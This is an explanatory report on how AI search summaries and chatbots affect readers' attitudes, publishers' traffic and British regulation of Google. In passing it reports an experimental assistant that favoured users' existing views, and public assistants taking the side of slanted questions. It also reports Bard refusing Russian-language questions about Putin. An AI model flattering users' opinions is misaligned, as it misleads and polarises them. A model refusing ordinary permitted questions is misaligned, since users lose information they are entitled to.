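Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested such a summary with 2,004 American adults in April 2025. (This is a different team from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, who measured how often overviews appear.) Participants saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral ones, in random order.

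Four groups of about 400 people also saw a summary of about 100 words that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from the same results. Each group's summary covered only the benefits or only the harms, and appeared at the top or in the middle of the page. A fifth group saw no summary. Participants then used six-point scales to rate their attitude to the subject, their intentions (such as how likely they were to drink raw milk) and their support for a related policy.

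The table shows how far the summaries moved people towards the side presented. The figures in brackets are Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Outcome | Benefits summary compared with none | Harms summary compared with none | Did placement matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points (0.25) | 0.40 points (0.27) | Yes, stronger at the top |
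| Intention | 0.15 points (0.09), not significant | 0.35 points (0.21) | No significant effect |
| Policy support | 0.06 points (0.04), not significant | 0.34 points (0.23) | No significant effect |

A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. With a d of 0.25, the average person who saw a benefits summary had a more favourable attitude than about 60% of those who saw none, compared with 50% if the summary had made no difference. This is a noticeable effect for one short text that added no information to the page.

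Xu, Dash and colleagues report that summaries influenced all three outcomes. For intentions and policy support, however, only the summaries about harms had a significant effect on their own. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant, so these results do not establish that warnings persuade better than praise.

The summary's position on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. A harms summary moved attitudes by 0.26 points more at the top of the page than in the middle. Combined with the average effect in the table, this implies a shift of about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle. For benefits summaries, the difference was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance. Position made no significant difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Moving AI answers further down the page might therefore weaken their influence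 without removing it.

The experiment did not include a balanced summary or one credited to a human author, so it measures the effect of a slanted text and does not show that people are especially open to persuasion by AI. The results pages also used invented web addresses that nobody could click, which removed the familiar names that readers use to judge a claim. Still, the summary shifted people's views even though everyone could see both sides of the argument. An overview that draws mainly on one side could do the same above a fair list of links.

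Summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who said they knew little about the subject. But the researchers asked how familiar people were with the subject only after showing them the page, so a persuasive summary may have changed their answers. If the pattern is real, AI answers most influence the readers who are least able to spot a mistake.

### Slanted questions and agreeable answers

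Everyone in that experiment saw a page for a fixed query, but people usually word their own searches. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) studied whether using a conversational assistant leads people to write more one-sided queries. The worry is selective exposure, people's tendency to look for information that agrees with what they already think.

The researchers asked 115 Americans to research a political question and write a short essay. The topics were universal health care, federal money for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement) and student debt. Some people used an ordinary search engine, some used a chat assistant built on GPT-4, and some used the same assistant with links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and nine were neutral.

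Sharma and colleagues measured slant by subtracting the share of each person's queries that went against their existing view from the share that agreed with it. The average was 1.5% with ordinary search, 15.0% with the assistant and 16.2% with the assistant and links. People made only three or four queries each, so the gap between ordinary search and the assistant, with or without links, is about half a query per person.

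Chat users wrote longer questions and often included their opinions. One complained about greedy and overpriced colleges while asking about debt forgiveness. The researchers suggest that people treat a chat more like a conversation, where stating an opinion is normal.

People who use ordinary search can also be selective about which links they open. The ordinary search group opened an average of 4.5 links to articles they were likely to agree with and 3.3 to articles on the other side. The measure of slanted queries doesn't count these choices, so it may exaggerate how much more selective the chat users were.

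People's stated beliefs barely changed in any group despite the slanted queries, and the essays leaned towards people's existing views to the same degree in all three. The groups did differ when participants read two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, people who had used ordinary search rated their agreement with the article on their own side 0.8 points higher than with the other article. The gap was 1.8 points for those who had used the assistant and 1.9 for those who had also seen links. This could be an early sign of polarisation, but each group had only about 38 people.

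A biased assistant had clearer effects. In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared the neutral assistant with one that favoured users' existing views and one that opposed them. The score for slanted queries was 42.9% with the agreeable assistant and 15.6% with the neutral one. Attitudes hardened by 0.27 points on a six-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

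Participants noticed when the assistant opposed them, but they did not rate the agreeable assistant as significantly more biased than the neutral one. User complaints about bias are therefore a poor way to tell whether an assistant flatters people's opinions. The opposing assistant made essays more balanced but did little to make people's queries less one-sided.

Public assistants may take the user's side when a question is slanted, even though they are not normally built to. For example, the slanted questions about Ukraine drew more Russian state-attributed sources. A reader who asks why the unions are wrecking the railways may therefore get a more one-sided answer than one who asks why there is a strike, and may not notice.

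### How far the results apply to news

None of these experiments used a story that had broken that day. The closest were those by Li and Aral and by Sharma and colleagues, which used long-running political debates. The other experiments with AI answers dealt with cars and health. People could be easier to influence on fresh news because they know less about it and have fewer other accounts to compare. They could also be more careful if they expect early reports to be wrong.

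Readers also discover only some errors. A passenger wrongly told that the trains are running will find out at the station, but someone who reads a false account of why the pay talks failed may never have a reason to question it. News answers can contain both factual mistakes that readers could catch, as in the car experiment, and a slant with no single false statement to catch, as in the health experiment.

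The experiments also lasted only one session. Xu, Dash and colleagues asked for people's opinions within minutes of showing them the page and did not ask again a week later. The effect may fade quickly, especially if other reports contradict the answer. But people who search every day see many AI answers. Mistakes that favour different sides at different times would partly cancel out, but a consistent preference for certain outlets or arguments would not, and experiments with a single exposure cannot measure its cumulative effect.

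### Answers that people did not ask for

None of these experiments gave people the same answer both by default, as AI Overviews do, and on request, as chatbots do, so they allow only indirect comparisons between the two.

People who distrust chatbots mostly avoid them, while people who distrust overviews still see them whenever they use Google. The average reader of an overview is therefore probably more sceptical than the average chatbot user. Readers may also pay less attention to text they did not request. In the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, about three-quarters of the people shown a summary seem to have noticed and read it, judging by how many rated its usefulness. Someone who has typed a question into a chatbot is more likely to read the reply.

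Scepticism about AI only partly protected people from being swayed by its summaries. Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who trusted AI, but summaries about harms shifted attitudes by a similar amount whether people trusted AI or not.

Readers who do not realise that AI wrote the overview may trust it as they trust Google. A clearer label might not help much, since Li and Aral found that people trusted text labelled as AI almost exactly as much as the same text without the label. A better test would show an answer automatically to some searchers and only if they pressed a button to others, then ask both groups about it a few days later.

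## What AI answers do to visits to news sites

If a reader opens none of the links in an AI answer, the publishers whose articles supplied it get no visit. Such "zero-click" searches existed before AI Overviews, since Google has long answered some questions on the results page with featured snippets. Publishers argue that overviews have made zero-click searches much more common. Google argues that the links in overviews lead people to sites they would not otherwise have found.

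Publishers were mostly wrong when they complained that news aggregators took their traffic. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, cite research showing that Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News became unavailable in Spain in 2014. But an aggregator shows a headline and links to the article, while an AI overview may tell readers all they wanted to know. To measure an overview's effect, researchers need to know what people would have clicked on without it.

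### Hiding the overview at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran the study reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* without Google's help. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. All of them used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only desktop browser. Each installed an extension that recorded their searches, results pages and clicks for two weeks.

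The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group, of 396 people, saw Google as usual. For the second group, of 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. For the third group, of 295, it sent every search to AI Mode. In the first two groups, more than 95% of people noticed no change or were unsure, so they had little reason to behave differently because of the experiment.

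Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On the rest, the extension had no overview to hide, so the two groups should have clicked equally often.

| | Google as usual | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search when Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks per search when it did not | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches when Google produced an overview | 72% | 54% |
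| Zero-click searches when it did not | 50% | 47% |

These clicks are on unpaid links to other websites, including links inside the overview. When an overview appeared, it reduced them from 0.61 to 0.38, or by 38%, but did not change clicks on adverts. The small differences on the other searches could be due to chance, which suggests that people in the second group weren't simply more likely to click.

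These figures come from an April 2026 draft. In a June revision, the averages are 0.37 and 0.62 and the fall is 39.8%, as PPC Land reported.

The percentage applies only to searches with an overview, so the loss across all searches is smaller. Suppose people make 1,000 searches and Google shows an overview for 420 of them:

420 × (0.61 − 0.38) = 96.6

Websites lose about 97 clicks. If the other 580 searches bring 0.63 clicks each, websites would have received about 622 clicks in total without overviews, so they lose roughly 16%.

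Publishers could recover some of the lost clicks if overviews led people to search more often. People who saw overviews made 98 searches on average and those who did not made 93, but the margin of error is wide enough that overviews could have either raised or lowered the number of searches. Total clicks per person are more informative because they include any clicks from extra searches. Over the two weeks, people made about 16 clicks on searches with a visible overview, while those whose overviews were hidden made 23.5 on the same kind of search.

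After two weeks, the researchers swapped the first two groups. About 60% of people had kept the extension, and the results were consistent with those of the first round, according to an interview with Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*.

### Placement, satisfaction and AI Mode

More than 80% of the overviews appeared at the top of the page, and these accounted for almost all of the effect. Hiding them raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Hiding an overview lower down made almost no difference (0.68 and 0.69). The researchers had listed this comparison in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), their public plan for the experiment, so they did not choose it after seeing the results.

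Moving overviews down the page might not restore the lost clicks. Google decides where each overview goes, and it may place them lower on searches where people already want to visit a particular site. Only an experiment that moved the same overview up and down could show whether the position itself affects clicks.

The first ordinary result lost the most. With an overview at the top of the page, it received 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. A newspaper that ranks first for a query may therefore lose about half of the visits that position used to bring.

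Removing overviews did not make people less satisfied. Both groups rated Google at about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal thinks this is because people read whatever is at the top of the page and are equally happy to visit websites when there is no overview. However, the survey came at the end of the two weeks, when people were unlikely to remember saving twenty seconds on a search, and he accepts that it may have missed small gains in convenience.

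People in the AI Mode group were much less satisfied, by more than a point, and many removed the extension or installed another one to get back to ordinary results. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual, counting searches with and without overviews. Because of the dropouts, Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory. The people who stayed may have been those most content to read an answer without clicking, which would exaggerate the fall. But the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, which makes clicks per search higher than if they had counted every question.

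### How far the result applies to news and phones

The experiment covered all types of searches, and the researchers did not report results for news sites separately. They found a clear fall in clicks from searches for information, which made up 71% of all searches in the June revision. Searches for a particular website or for something to buy showed no clear effect, but there were fewer of them.

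The effect on news sites depends largely on how often an overview appears. In the NewzDash figures for March 2026, the rate was 5.4% for breaking news and major headlines and 60.5% for health news. If every overview reduced clicks by 0.23, as in the experiment, there would be about 12 fewer clicks per 1,000 searches for breaking news and major headlines, and 139 fewer for health news. The true loss per overview could be larger or smaller. A reader who wants to know which day a rail strike starts needs only a date, whereas someone following the pay talks may want a full report from a newspaper they trust.

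Google has also changed the page since the experiment ended in February. In June it began putting carousels of news articles inside overviews. These could bring back some visits, but Agarwal told Seufert that their effect was not yet known.

The extension worked only on desktop computers. An overview fills more of a phone's screen and pushes the first link further down, so the loss could be greater there. But people also use phones for different searches, so the 38% can't be assumed to apply to phones. The result also depends on the mix of users, because hiding overviews added 0.32 clicks per search among people over 37 and 0.18 among younger people. The effect was also larger among people who were comfortable with AI tools.

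### Comparisons without random assignment

Most other studies compare searches that produced an overview with searches that did not. This comparison cannot establish cause, because the searches also differ in other ways. Questions produce overviews far more often than short queries do, and someone who asks a question may click less often than someone who types the name of a newspaper.

The best-known comparison of search pages with and without AI summaries is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which used the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. When a page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%. Adding the two gives 9%, which is 40% lower than the 15% of visits in which people clicked on an ordinary result when there was no summary.

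This is close to the experiment's result, and the experiment helps to explain why. When Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews, people clicked almost as often on searches that would have had one (0.61) as on the others (0.66). The two kinds of search were therefore fairly similar, so simply comparing searches with and without overviews was not badly misleading, although researchers had to hide the overviews to find this out.

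Pew Research Center's figures have other weaknesses. The researchers reran the 68,879 searches between 7 and 17 April and recorded those results, not the pages people had originally seen. A click counted only if the next page someone visited matched a link in the new results, which may be why the click rates are so much lower than in the experiment. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* adds that the comparison ignores older features such as featured snippets, which also affect how often people click. Only 5% of the summaries linked to news sites, so the study provides little direct evidence about news.

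Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used Wikipedia to estimate the causal effect of Google's AI overviews on page views. Google introduced overviews in the United States in spring 2024, several months before introducing them in India, Japan, Indonesia or Brazil. The researchers compared views of 52,262 English articles with views of the same articles in Hindi, Japanese, Indonesian and Portuguese, before and after the American launch. This design, called difference-in-differences, can show whether overviews caused a change in views if views in all the languages would have changed in the same way without them.

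The result depends heavily on whether "the same way" means by the same number of views or by the same percentage. The April 2026 version of the paper compares numbers of views. English articles lost an average of 242 daily views each, while the others lost about 21, since they had far fewer to begin with. The paper's main result is the difference of about 221 views, which is 15% of the original English average. In percentage terms, English views fell by 16.6% and the others by 13.5%, so English views fell by only about 4% relative to the others.

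Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reported in September that a later version of the paper estimates the loss of search referrals (visits through links in search results) at about 5%, much lower than the earlier 15%. The 5% is a causal estimate only if no other change affected English readers differently from other readers. It is also an average over all search visits, most of which probably involved no overview in 2024, so it is compatible with a loss of 38% on the searches that had one.

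In an earlier experiment, researchers at HEC Montréal, a Canadian business school, gave people search tasks with and without an AI Overview and measured their clicks and pupil size, which indicates mental effort. The overviews made no significant difference to clicks or satisfaction, the researchers wrote in an article republished by Stuff.

The controlled experiment could show cause, but it was a poor test of everyday habits. People searched for things the researchers had chosen, in a laboratory where they knew they were being watched, and they may have opened links to complete the task properly. Laboratory studies that measure pupil size also tend to be small, so they can easily miss a real effect. Agarwal and Sen's result deserves more weight because it comes from tens of thousands of searches that people made for their own purposes.

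### Why publishers have lost more than the experiment predicts

Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to figures from the audience measurement company Chartbeat in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That is much more than the 16% fall in the worked example and twice as steep as the previous year's decline. If referrals fell by 20% and then 40%, a publisher that got 100 visits from Google in July 2024 would be getting about 48 two years later.

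AI Overviews are unlikely to explain all of the 40% fall. A loss of 38% per search would not produce it even if Google had gone from showing no overviews to showing one on every search during that year, and overviews were already common in July 2025. News publishers may lose more per overview than other sites do, and some of their readers may have moved to AI Mode or chatbots. But Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* that referrals from Google Discover, the feed of recommended articles in Google's app, also fell more steeply. People do not reach Discover by typing a query, so overviews cannot have replaced those visits directly.

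Other traffic figures have similar problems. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, show American visits to top news sites falling 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But interest in news was unusually high in November 2024 because of the presidential election. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that both search referrals and direct visits to newspaper sites fell after May 2024. People who type in a newspaper's address do not see an AI overview first, so the fall in direct visits points to other causes as well. Google also changed its ranking in August 2024.

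The effects vary widely between publishers. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025, a worst-case figure, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*. Le Monde reported no loss of audience since AI Overviews launched in France, according to Southern (2026) in *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far*. This was an early result, because France still had no AI Overviews in March 2026, and growth in Le Monde's app traffic and subscriptions may have offset any loss from search.

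### Google's objections

Google dismissed Pew Research Center's study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports. The criticism is partly fair, because the researchers reran the searches weeks later. It applies much less to the experiment, which recorded people's own searches as they happened and changed only whether they saw the overview.

Google also argues that overviews create new opportunities for people to reach websites, as Muscat (2025) reported in *Fewer clicks on links with an AI summary*. Some sites can gain visits this way even though total clicks fall. But Agarwal and Sen write in a ProMarket article that links inside overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment, so any visits gained were too few to offset the loss.

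Another argument is that the remaining visits are worth more, and Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has called them "higher-quality clicks". If overviews mainly removed short visits, the remaining ones should be longer on average. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the two groups in how often people went back to the results, how often they left a site within ten seconds or how long they stayed.

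Sen suggested to Seufert that Google may be measuring something else. The extension could not show whether people later bought something, and clicks from inside overviews were too few to analyse separately. Google has far more data, and Agarwal assumes it has run its own version of the experiment on millions of users. Sen had seen no such data from the company at the time of the interview.

### Two survey figures that people confuse

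A widely repeated figure makes visits to news sites from chatbots look rarer than they are. In the 2026 Digital News Report, 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often clicked through to news sources from an AI chatbot, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, but PPC Land presented it as a share of chatbot users, which would mean that hardly any of them regularly open a source.

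In fact, the 4% is a share of everyone in the survey, including people who never use a chatbot for news. The Reuters Institute puts the share who do use one at 9% in the same markets. Dividing one by the other gives the share of users:

4% ÷ 9% ≈ 44%

Roughly four in ten chatbot news users say they often open the source, an estimate calculated from two rounded numbers. The Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026) attributes the low overall share of people who often click through mostly to how few people get news this way. In South Korea, 14% use chatbots for news and 8% say they often click through. In Britain, the figures are 4% and 1%.

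Publishers can use the 4% to estimate the size of this audience and the 44% to see how its members behave. Neither figure can be compared with the 1% of visits in which Pew Research Center saw people click on a link in a Google summary, because Pew counted page visits rather than people and used browsing records rather than memory. Someone who opens a source twice a week might sincerely describe this as "often", even if they ignore the links in fifty other answers.

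### From lost visits to less reporting

Publishers' larger fear is that losing visits will reduce their revenue, that they will then do less reporting, and that assistants will have less to retrieve as a result. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before it.

Researchers have measured the loss of visits in a randomised experiment, though not for news sites in particular, and have measured only part of how visits affect revenue. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited in March and April 2026. The share was 60% for sport, 37% for politics and 29% for law and government. These pages earn money when someone opens them, so they lose revenue when readers don't visit. But the researchers did not measure how many visits or how much money any page lost. Sites covering subjects with a low share may also lose revenue, because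 many sites without adverts depend on subscriptions.

Publishers' own accounts provide some evidence. Xu and colleagues mention the music site Stereogum, which blames AI overviews for a 70% drop in its advertising revenue, and a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Neither is a newspaper, and a struggling business cannot easily separate the effect of overviews from that of other changes.

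AI overviews seem to harm Google's own advertising less than they harm news sites. Xu and colleagues found adverts on 2.2% of the search pages with overviews they collected, in a separate part of the page from the AI text. The share is low because few companies advertise on trending searches. In the experiment, people clicked on adverts just as often whether or not they saw an overview.

Visits also bring publishers more than advertising revenue. Agarwal and Sen point out that visits help a publisher turn occasional readers into subscribers, build its reputation and learn what its audience wants. Paying publishers to use their articles would not replace these benefits. Letting publishers opt out of overviews would not necessarily bring the visits back either, since Google could still answer the question from another site's page.

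None of these studies measured whether lost search traffic has reduced the amount of reporting. A reduction is plausible because reporters are expensive, but a publisher could instead raise subscription prices, cut other costs or find readers through an app, as Le Monde seems to have done. Counting articles would not settle the question, because a newspaper under financial pressure might publish more short rewrites and fewer investigations.

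The last step, from less reporting to worse answers, is a prediction. Xu and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which good sources become scarcer, overviews rely more on posts by ordinary users, the overviews' claims match their sources less often, and publishers have even less reason to invest in original work. Their data give little support to the idea that weaker sources lead to less faithful overviews, since overviews with more credible sources were hardly any more faithful to them.

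Worse answers are more likely to come from gaps in coverage. Most of the chatbot errors in the test with BBC stories began with the search, and searches would fail more often if there were fewer original reports. If a town's only newspaper stops sending a reporter to council meetings, an assistant asked about a planning vote may find only the council's press release or a post by an opponent of the plan.

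## What search companies decide and what regulators require

Google decides which questions get an AI answer, which pages the answer can draw on and where the links go. Until 2026, a publisher could keep its text out of AI Overviews only by giving up the snippets under its ordinary search results or by leaving Google altogether. British rules published in June 2026 require Google to let publishers opt out of the AI features alone, and the European Commission is examining whether Google's opt-out is effective.

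### Subjects without answers

Outsiders often discover that a company was withholding answers on a subject only when it stops doing so. When Aral and colleagues ran a fixed list of queries in 2024 and 2025, the share of Covid queries for which Google produced an AI Overview rose from 1% to 66%. The share for all American queries on the list rose from 42% to 67%. The 2024 Covid rate was so far below the overall rate that Google appears to have deliberately restricted overviews on the subject, then lifted the restriction.

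Aral and colleagues attribute the change in Google's treatment of Covid to politics, but their measurements don't show why it happened. Political pressure could have caused the jump, but Google may also have become more confident in the model's answers about health, or decided that false claims about the pandemic had become less dangerous. More queries would not show which explanation is right, though internal documents might.

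Companies also decide which questions their chatbots refuse. Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh reported in *The Silence of the LLMs* (2023) that Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini, consistently refused questions in Russian about Vladimir Putin, even when Google Search offered the information. The cause may have been a filter meant to prevent mistakes about a sensitive figure, or caution about the Russian government, but users can't tell which from the refusal itself.

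Refusing to answer questions prevents some errors. In March 2024, Google announced restrictions on Gemini's answers about elections, but by the 2026 American midterms the chatbot was answering more of these questions. Voters could get more help from it, but they also had more chances to read something wrong.

### Crawler blocks, licences and advertisements

A company needs a copy of a newspaper's article before its assistant can use the article. Companies collect web pages with software called crawlers, and a website can publish a file that instructs particular crawlers not to collect its pages. A newspaper that blocks OpenAI's crawlers gives up its chance of a link in ChatGPT but keeps its visitors from Google. Google is harder to block because it uses the same crawler for ordinary search and AI Overviews. Google's older control, Google-Extended, covers AI products outside search, such as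 the Gemini app, but not AI Overviews.

This could explain an odd result in IPPR's British test. The BBC, which tries to block AI companies' crawlers, appeared in none of the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini but in 52.5% of AI Overviews. Such a gap would appear if the BBC had refused its material to Gemini but stayed in ordinary search. A company-wide preference at Google for or against the BBC would not produce it, because both Gemini and AI Overviews come from Google.

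Licences can have the opposite effect. The Guardian signed an agreement with OpenAI in February 2025 and appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers in the same test. One case does not prove that the licence was responsible. But AI companies have signed mostly with large publishers, so if licences affect the choice of sources, a local newspaper is at a disadvantage however good its reporting. Users have no way of knowing which outlets were unavailable to the assistant.

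Google has started paying some publishers in pilot deals, and has reportedly threatened to exclude those that opt out of AI Overviews (Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, argues that no other AI company has this kind of power over publishers, because no other runs a search index that publishers need to be in (Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*).

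Google also decides whether to put ads in its AI answers. It has told advertisers that it was bringing ads to AI Overviews on desktop computers in the United States and experimenting with ads in AI Mode responses. News readers may not see many of them, since few companies advertise on trending searches. If paid links spread within the answers, readers will have to tell them apart from citations. The more immediate problem for publishers is that Google has little financial reason to restore the clicks that websites lost, because overviews did not reduce ad clicks in the browser experiment.

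### The British rules

In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA impose rules of conduct on the company. The CMA published its rules on publishers' content on 3 June 2026 and its rules on fair ranking on 17 June. It defines a "publisher" as anyone, in any country, who makes content available on the web, but the rules on content apply only to AI answers shown to people in Britain.

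| What Google must do | Deadline | Main risk addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Let publishers withhold their content from its AI | 3 December 2026 | Lost visits |
| Let them do so page by page in search | 3 March 2027 | Lost visits, errors |
| Explain how its AI uses their content | 3 December 2026 | Hidden selection |
| Report how often people see and click their links in AI features | 3 December 2026 | Lost visits |
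| Attribute content clearly and accurately | 3 December 2026 | Errors, hidden selection |
| Rank results by objective criteria, including in AI features | Imposed 17 June 2026 | Hidden selection |

None of these duties is aimed at people who plant pages to manipulate answers, which Google's own spam policies cover.

The first duty lets a newspaper keep its articles out of AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in ordinary results. Google may not rank the newspaper's pages lower or display them differently for opting out. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the reasoning behind the rules, also describes a provision against retaliation in other countries. A publisher can also withhold its work from training, including fine-tuning, in which a company later adjusts a model for a particular job. Google does not have to remove what its models have already learned.

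This protection has a gap. Google is not allowed to get round a publisher's choice by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site, but it can still use open-source datasets. These seem to include public archives such as Common Crawl, which may already hold copies of the same articles. When publishers objected, the CMA replied that anyone can use such datasets.

Google opposed the page-by-page control, arguing that it would have to revisit pages constantly and that users would get a fragmented service. The CMA had seen no evidence that more crawling would be necessary and pointed out that Google already offers page-level controls for other purposes. However, the CMA gave Google nine months to build this one instead of six. The control should be useful to a newspaper that wants to withhold its investigations from AI answers but keep its television listings in them.

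Publishers also wanted separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. They feared that Google would tie the two together, forcing a newspaper that needed the visibility of AI Overviews to accept AI Mode as well. Google argued that Search is a single product and that the two features increasingly work as one. The CMA decided that separate switches might make the controls too complicated and that publishers could make meaningful choices without them.

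Some critics wanted Google to be required to get a publisher's consent before using its work. Others wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that publishers could block one and allow the other. The CMA considers separate crawlers about as effective as better controls but less proportionate. Even with separate crawlers, someone would still have to check what Google did with the pages inside its own systems.

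### Explanations, links and ranking

Google's duty to explain is limited. It must describe how its AI uses publishers' content, what each control does and what the exceptions are. It does not have to list every product involved, and it can leave out commercial information if disclosing it might significantly harm Google's legitimate interests. A newspaper can therefore expect to learn how the system works in general, but not why an overview about the rail strike left out its article.

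Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit content clearly and accurately and give readers a clear way to reach it. An earlier draft referred to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that it would be hard to tell which ones do, and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links. The CMA dropped the phrase because it was ambiguous and technically difficult to apply. The final wording also lets Google consider design aesthetics and user experience. Publishers had asked for "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard, but the final wording includes neither.

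The CMA also dropped a plan to make Google publish figures on how factual its answers are. It accepted that Google could be put at a disadvantage if it were the only company to publish them, since readers could not compare them with its rivals' figures, and it had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less factual than theirs. Google must still explain what it does to ensure and measure factuality. But the public will still rely on outside studies for error rates, such as the 11% of claims that Xu and colleagues found unsupported.

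A publisher whose article Google misreports has no special complaints procedure. The CMA rejected one as too onerous for an index of several billion websites and noted that users can already rate answers with a thumbs up or down. From March 2027, the publisher will be able to withdraw the page. That may stop Google from misreporting the article again, but it won't correct what people have already read, and the same mistake could reappear through another site's version of the story.

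The second set of rules deals with ranking. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. Google must also explain how ranking works, give notice of important changes and let publishers raise concerns about penalties imposed by its reviewers. Objective criteria do not guarantee variety, because a rule that favours sites with many links from elsewhere could still send most citations to a few large newspapers. The right to challenge a penalty can help an honest site that Google has wrongly classed as spam, but it can also help a promotional site that Google has classed correctly.

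Google must send the CMA a report on its compliance every six months for the first year and, if that year goes well, annually after that. Publishers asked for an independent audit at the start, which Google called disproportionate. The CMA decided against one but can commission outside reports later. It will monitor how many publishers use the controls, what happens to their traffic and whether Google signs more deals with them.

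### What opting out costs

Google began testing its opt-out switch with some British site owners in June 2026 and made it available worldwide on 31 August. The switch is in Search Console, Google's free tool for people who run websites. It covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Discover together, and Google says opting out does not affect a site's ranking elsewhere in search. A site that opts out gets no visits from any of these features.

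Discover makes the choice harder for news publishers. David Buttle, who founded a publishers' coalition on AI standards, argues that publishers may hesitate to use a switch that affects so many features at once (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). He thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic that they stay voluntarily without being paid.

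A newspaper that opts out of having its work used in AI-written text might also lose some of its most visible ordinary headlines. Wilson-Beales (2026) notes in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* that such a site could lose its place in the Top Stories carousels inside overviews, according to reports that Google has not confirmed.

Radsch's main objection is that publishers have to opt out one at a time. The browser experiment by Agarwal and Sen illustrates the problem. If ten equally popular newspapers shared all the clicks from 1,000 searches that produce an overview, each would get 37, based on the revised paper's figure of 0.37 clicks per search. About three of these would come from links in the overview and 34 from ordinary results.

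- If one newspaper opts out, Google can write the overview from the other nine. The newspaper loses its three clicks and is left with 34.
- If all ten opt out and the overview disappears, searches bring 0.62 clicks each, and every newspaper gets 62.

All ten would gain by leaving together, but the first to leave would lose. Google might still produce the overview using material from the union, the train operators or a forum, and then even a joint withdrawal would fail. British publishers made a similar point to the CMA, which promised to bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if necessary.

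The example assumes that a newspaper's ordinary links get no more clicks after it opts out, which may be too pessimistic. One site that opted out estimated that AI features had been sending it 21% of its clicks, according to *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026). The site also saw a possible rise in clicks on its regular listings, so it may have lost less than 21% overall. The same may not be true for a newspaper with a dozen rivals covering the same story.

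Some people in the industry want publishers to test the control anyway. At a conference in London in June, speakers told publishers it would be a "travesty" if none of them used it, Tobitt reported. But by November many publishers were waiting to find out how many visits they could lose. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the product review site Trusted Reviews.

### The click data

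The data they were waiting for began to arrive on 1 December, two days before the British deadline. Google's first reports on its AI features, announced in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), counted impressions (the number of times a site's links appeared) but not clicks. The new reports add clicks and the click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions). Schwartz (2026) reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that Google is rolling them out worldwide, although the CMA could require them only for Britain.

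Google announced at the same time that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. In one of the first independent checks, the combined rate across ten sites was less than half as high in AI features as in web search (Southern, 2026, *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*). In another, Wilson-Beales, a consultant to publishers, found a lower rate in AI features on most of the sites he checked. Between the two periods he compared, impressions in AI features rose on all of these sites, while the click-through rate fell on most of them.

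Both Google and its critics can be right, because Google counts sites and the ten-site check combines their clicks. Imagine two sites that each have a click-through rate of 3% in Search overall. In AI features, the small one gets 40 clicks from 1,000 impressions, or 4%, and the large one gets 990 from 99,000, or 1%. Half of the sites do better in AI features, as Google says, but the combined rate is:

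(40 + 990) ÷ (1,000 + 99,000) = 1.03%

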